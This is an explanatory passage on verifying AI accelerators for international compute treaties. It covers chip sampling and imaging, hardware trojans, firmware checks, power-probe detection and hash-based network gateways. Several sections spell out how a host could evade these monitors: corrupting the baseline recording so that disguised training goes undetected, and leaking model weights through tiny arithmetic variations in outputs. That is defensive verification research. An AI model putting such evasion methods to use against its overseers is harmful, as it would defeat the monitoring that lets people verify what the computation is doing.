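An appendix to Baker and colleagues' paper divides the work into four steps. The designer discloses the chip's design, inspectors confirm that the finished chips match it, experts search it for weaknesses, and the parties repair or avoid whatever the experts find. These checks matter most when the host operates hardware whose supplier the monitoring party distrusts, as when the United States monitors Chinese accelerators.

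Choosing a supplier offers little protection, because the host already owns its accelerators. An anonymous purchase can protect a few processors, but the handful of companies that make accelerators would notice an order for 100,000. Making the chips domestically would not remove the danger either. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors*, the expert Hicks calls it unrealistic to assume that spies couldn't reach a factory in the United States. Another expert, Oberg, says the industry has little information about the security of the design blocks that companies license from one another, so even an honest designer may not know everything its chip contains.

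### Drawing samples from 100,000 chips

Random selection works better in a data centre than it did with ten detectors. A single rigged detector can pass a fake warhead, but a single altered accelerator can hide only a hundred-thousandth of the centre's work. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of chips for months, so a host that wanted to hide one behind altered chips would have to alter at least 1% of them. The sampling rule used earlier for processors gives these numbers for a 95% chance of drawing at least one altered chip:

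| Altered accelerators | Chips to open | Cost of those chips at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1,000 (1%) | 298 | $8.9 million |
| 100 (0.1%) | About 2,950 | About $89 million |
| All 100,000 | 1, if the inspection can see the change | $30,000 |

The price is the 2023 figure that Baker and colleagues use for NVIDIA's H100. The last column excludes the cost of preparing and imaging the chips. Even so, 298 chips are only 0.3% of a stock worth $3 billion.

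If the laboratory recognises an altered chip only half the time, it has to open about 600 chips instead of 298, which would cost about $18 million. The parties could measure the laboratory's success rate by mixing in deliberately altered chips. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, an online forum post, drafts such a test but leaves open what should happen when an inspector misses a planted chip or flags one that nobody planted, which could contain a real trojan or a speck of dust. The post suggests doing the analysis in public, as some election officials do when they recount votes. Manufacturing altered chips for the test would be expensive, and the Bochum researchers avoided this by altering the design files instead.

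Custody is harder for accelerators than for detectors, because the chips are in use and the stock keeps changing. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of chip use, based on figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would have about 48 failures a day. If one failure in ten led to a replacement, about 1,750 new chips would enter the building every year, and the host could include altered ones. The inspectors would therefore have to repeat the draw. Taking 298 chips every three months would use up about 1,200 a year, worth about $36 million.

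Inspectors could keep this cost down by checking seals on a large sample of server cases and opening only a few chips. They shouldn't accept failed chips as their sample, since the host could decide which chips fail. An accelerator that has run a secret model might retain traces of it, so the host would probably want the laboratory to work at the host's site or to take its sample of chips before they enter service.

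In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) roughly estimated that the inspector funding and disruption to facilities needed to inspect AI data centres would be similar to or less than those for the nuclear material inspections that states already accept. His optimism depended on somebody first developing secure, private and affordable ways to check the hardware. A laboratory that can take apart an accelerator would be part of that.

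### When the monitoring party distrusts the designer

A laboratory needs an agreed design to compare its samples with. The Bochum team had trustworthy design files for its chips. A monitoring party that distrusts the designer must also check the design files, and Baker and colleagues describe how it could do this.

Inspectors would first compare the images of the chip with the layout the designer handed over. They would then confirm that this layout contains the circuit in the claimed netlist, with no additions such as the analog trigger that Yang and colleagues put in a processor. They could do this by working out the circuit from the images. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how this work has moved from manual analysis to graph theory and machine learning. Alternatively, inspectors could rerun the design software and check whether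 it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that the software may give a different layout on each run, and that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores at once. They list matching a scanned layout to design code as an unsolved research problem.

Even if a chip matches its design perfectly, the design itself may contain a backdoor. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models could help find backdoors and describes the existing methods as labour-intensive. Its case study focuses on one module of an open-source NVIDIA accelerator design. Two rival states would have to review the whole security system of a commercial chip, along with every circuit that could bypass it.

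The designer would also have to reveal trade secrets to a rival state. Baker and colleagues offer several reasons why this may be less harmful than it seems. The parties could build the security module from open-source designs, so that the designer reveals less. Customers might value a chip that outsiders have checked. Thieves have also reportedly taken much of the leading companies' design work. A competitor can also buy an accelerator and image it, but it would probably learn far more from the design code, which shows what each part is for.

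A protected computer could compare the chip with the design without showing the design to the inspectors, but the parties would first have to trust that computer, which raises the same problem. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) suggests that neutral verification bodies could help overcome the industry's secrecy, though such a body would face the same doubts as a third-country foundry.

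Inspecting a chip under a microscope can't reveal whether anyone else has its secret keys. If the maker kept a copy of the key that signs the records, it could forge them even if the chip's silicon is flawless. Bellemare (2024) points out in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* that the protected areas in today's processors rely on the manufacturer to vouch for them and don't withstand physical attacks. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the maker's keys, a routine function of cryptographic systems, and generating new ones securely. The circuit that generates them would then need careful inspection, since a trojan like the one Becker and colleagues designed could make the new keys predictable.

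### Faster ways to image a 100-layer chip

Baker and colleagues cite ASML, a maker of chip-printing machines, as saying that a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. To estimate how long imaging them all would take, suppose a microscope records 100 million pixels a second and each pixel covers a square two nanometres wide. One square millimetre then takes about 42 minutes. An accelerator with tens of billions of transistors covers several hundred square millimetres. At 500 square millimetres, one layer would take about two weeks and 100 layers about four years. The upper layers have coarser wiring and would go faster, but this estimate leaves out the time needed to remove each layer and prepare the surface.

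Imaging only the security module would save the most time. If the module covers one square millimetre, the same microscope could photograph all 100 layers in about three days. But NVIDIA's accelerators have no dedicated security module, so inspectors would have to examine the broader-purpose processor and everything it connects to.

The module could also be a decoy. A dishonest designer could put a genuine open-source security module on the chip but let a different circuit decide which firmware runs. Inspectors who photographed the module would find that it matched the published design, but would learn nothing about the circuit in control. Baker and colleagues say the monitoring party must confirm that the chip actually uses the module. Inspectors would have to trace its wires to the circuits that load firmware and sign records, and show that those circuits respond to no other signal. Testing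 whether the chip rejects unapproved firmware is also useful, but a designer could build the hidden circuit to reject it until a trigger arrives.

Another shortcut is to grind each of 100 copies of the chip down to a different layer. With 100 microscopes, the work takes two weeks instead of four years, and the chips cost $3 million. Like dividing a die among the three detector samples, this works poorly if only some of the chips were altered. Suppose 1% of the accelerators have an alteration that shows in only one layer. The chance that a sampled chip is altered and has been ground down to the right layer is 1 in 10,000. Inspectors would have to open about 30,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding the alteration, compared with 298 if they imaged every layer of each one.

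Laboratories could also photograph several copies of the same layer at once, because they need more than one to separate real features from noise. Photographing three copies of each layer within the same two weeks would take 300 chips, worth $9 million, and 300 microscopes. Finally, laboratories could image each layer faster by using many electron beams, or by slicing the chip from top to bottom and giving each slice to a different machine. Baker and colleagues note that some machines for drawing masks already use 260,000 beams. Unlike those machines, a microscope would also need to record a separate signal for each beam.

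Baker and colleagues say that inspectors could use these methods "in principle" and acknowledge that they would be very expensive, but don't estimate a price. The evidence since then covers much less than a whole accelerator. The improved comparison that Dorschel and colleagues published in 2026 covered chips of 28 nanometres and larger, and X-rays have resolved only small parts of newer ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary on-site inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour. It also quotes another group, which judged the strictest form of AI auditing, including destructive tests on hardware samples, to be "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

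### Testing accelerators while they work

Destructive inspection reveals little about the chips that stay in service, so the parties would also test those. An accelerator is easier to test than the warhead detector in one respect, because inspectors can give it a computation and compare its answer with that of a different make of chip. Baker and colleagues suggest this for accelerators that the monitoring party runs itself. The comparison would expose a trojan that often causes wrong answers, but not one that stays inactive until triggered, or one that leaves the answers unchanged and falsifies the record. Simulating the accelerator on trusted chips would be a closer check, but according to one of their interviewees it costs about 10,000 times as much as running the chip.

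An untrusted designer could also understate the chip's speed. If an accelerator can do 20% more work than specified, 100,000 of them have spare capacity equal to 20,000 declared chips, which a host could use without leaving a gap in the records. Inspectors could compare the chip with models whose speed they know. They could also use images of the circuit to count the operations it can do per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

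A chip normally measures its own firmware, so a malicious startup program could report a clean result, as a rigged detector could. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors image only the memory that stores this program, a much smaller job than imaging the whole chip. Manufacturers often write the program permanently into the silicon, in which case any flaw the inspectors find can't be corrected.

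The parties must also show that the approved firmware keeps running after the check. Baker and colleagues propose a counter in the chip that counts every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware, so a host couldn't swap the firmware out and back unnoticed. Inspectors could instead query the chip at random times, or use an electricity meter on its power cable to see whether it has run without interruption. Of these methods, only the meter doesn't rely on the chip.

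### Separate devices and how both sides would vet them

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of separate monitoring device. A network tap records data that passes between machines, and an analog sensor records a physical quantity such as power use or temperature. If a sensor cost $200, opening 298 of them would cost about $60,000 instead of $8.9 million, and there would be much less inside each one.

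A tap or sensor can still contain a hidden function. The host would fear a transmitter or a way to sabotage its machines, and the monitoring party would fear that the host had made the device always report normal readings. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same published design, kept as simple as possible and perhaps developed together. The host could scan the finished devices, take a random sample apart and watch their manufacture and assembly. It would also restrict what they can send and keep them off the internet. The monitoring party could buy the parts from suppliers it trusts, put the devices in tamper-evident cases and regularly inspect a random few. These are largely the same procedures as for the warhead detector, which is about as simple.

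The main weakness of devices attached to AI accelerators is that they monitor the accelerators only from outside, so a small amount of undeclared work could go unnoticed. Taps on the links between individual accelerators would capture the most information, but manufacturers keep that hardware secret or build it into the same package as the chip, so somebody would have to redesign it. A tap is also useless if the data is encrypted and the monitoring party has no access to the key. If every accelerator needed its own device, the parties would have to make and install millions. One device per server rack would reduce the number but leave larger margins of error.

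*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes an open-source "guarantee processor", something between a chip feature and an external sensor. It would monitor an accelerator from inside a protective case that they share, and it could enforce rules as well as check them. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that researchers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. They describe a case that could destroy the chip if it detects tampering, so the host would also have to worry about a fault or a trojan triggering that response. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the proposal's technical volume, listed both a trustworthy processor and a tamper-evident case as future projects.

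### A probe on one accelerator

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports the most direct recent test of an external sensor. Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the GPU idled, answered requests with a small language model, or trained one. Some of the training was disguised, for example by running it in short bursts between requests.

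In two earlier studies that Kimpson summarises, programs learned to recognise AI training from labelled examples. They were right 97% and 98% of the time, but one program's detection rate fell to 43% against a disguise it had not seen before. Kimpson instead gave his program only recordings of permitted work and had it flag anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training. In a day of recordings, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, typically within three seconds.

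In 8.8 hours of permitted work, the program raised one false alarm. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate 100,000 accelerators would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once, which is reasonable if they only want to catch projects that need thousands of chips.

The recording of permitted work has the same role as the warhead template, and a dishonest host could corrupt it. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the windows in a separate recording of permitted work exceeded it. When he added 18 windows of training to the 340 in that recording, training made up just over 5% of the total. The threshold rose into the range of the training scores, and the program missed one type of hidden training completely. It raised no extra alarms that would have revealed the problem. A test with ordinary,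 undisguised training would not have revealed it either, because the program still flagged more than 99% of that training.

A monitoring party could make the recordings on its own accelerators, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but those accelerators would have to match the host's chips closely. Kimpson used one accelerator and one model design with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. He assumed the host couldn't touch the probe, and he didn't test a host that adjusts its disguise after studying the program.

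The host also has reason for concern, because power recordings can reveal secrets. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second at 16 bits each, or 3.2 million bits a second from every accelerator. The host would probably insist that the readings stay in the building and that only an alarm come out. The monitoring party would then again depend on a device that shows a pass or a fail.

### A gateway without a jointly trusted chip

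Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, which avoids the need for a chip that both sides trust. A processor hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the monitoring party, while the host stores the data. The monitoring party can later pick hashes at random and require the host to submit the matching data to a protected facility, which checks whether it fits the declared work. Checking a record doesn't destroy it, so the sample can be large. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

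The monitoring party's processor handles the host's unencrypted traffic, so a trojan in it could do great harm. To guard against this, the host uses a passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre and has no electronics to tamper with. The splitter gives the host an exact copy of everything the processor sends. Since the same data always produces the same hash, the host can recompute each hash and detect any extra or altered bit. The host also controls a second device that forwards the hashes at regular times, so their timing cannot carry a message. The monitoring party checks that device through its own splitter.

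Either side could hide data in the random numbers that ordinary network traffic contains, much as Simmons hid it in signatures. The gateway replaces these numbers with ones that both parties generate together, as in the draw with two envelopes.

The gateway records only the traffic that enters or leaves the data centre, so the host could still do forbidden work inside and try to smuggle out the results. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a dishonest host could hide about 0.1 bits in each word fragment that its AI models produce, because the checks have to tolerate tiny differences in arithmetic between runs. At full capacity, 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The host could also send data through deliberate interruptions disguised as hardware failures, but only about 1,000 bits a day. Software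 that makes the arithmetic exactly repeatable would prevent most of the larger leak, and some developers have already published such software.

Nobody had built the gateway when the paper appeared. A simulation processed 39 million bits a second, about 2,500 times slower than a single fast data-centre link. Other engineers, however, have built devices that clean traffic at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a few months' work by a small team of engineers. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes workshop participants planning small demonstrations of network taps with off-the-shelf parts.

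### Whether inspection can ever clear a rival's chip

The proposals for separate devices differ most over how much an inspection can prove. In the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) proposes that each side repeat the host's declared computations on hardware it trusts and that the results then be compared. Cankaya treats any foreign-made chip as untrusted "even if inspected", arguing that nobody knows how to prove an advanced chip free of supply-chain attacks. He would build each tap from several very simple devices from different suppliers, guard them physically, and keep the cost below 10%, ideally 1%, of the price of the accelerators.

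Baker and colleagues think extensive disclosure and inspection could make a shared device trustworthy. This seems reasonable for a simple device, since the Bochum laboratory found nearly all the planted changes in chips of 28 nanometres and larger, and two states could keep lookalike cells out of their design. Cankaya's rule is safer against a change in doping or a chip swapped inside its package, and using several small devices costs little. It is also the better rule for accelerators, because no published inspection has come close to covering one. Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single countermeasure is enough and recommend layers of checks, with the strictest for the chips where an attack would do most harm. Inspectors could combine Baker's approach with Cankaya's by opening a sample of devices whose design already assumes that some are rigged.

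If the parties could not agree that any of this was good enough, they could turn the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, requires this wherever its oversight body cannot be confident that accelerators are not doing forbidden work. On-site inspectors, or another method the body has approved, would have to confirm continually that the chips stayed off. Checking that a chip is off is far easier than checking what a running chip is computing, and it doesn't require trusting the chip, but the host would have to leave $3 billion of hardware idle.
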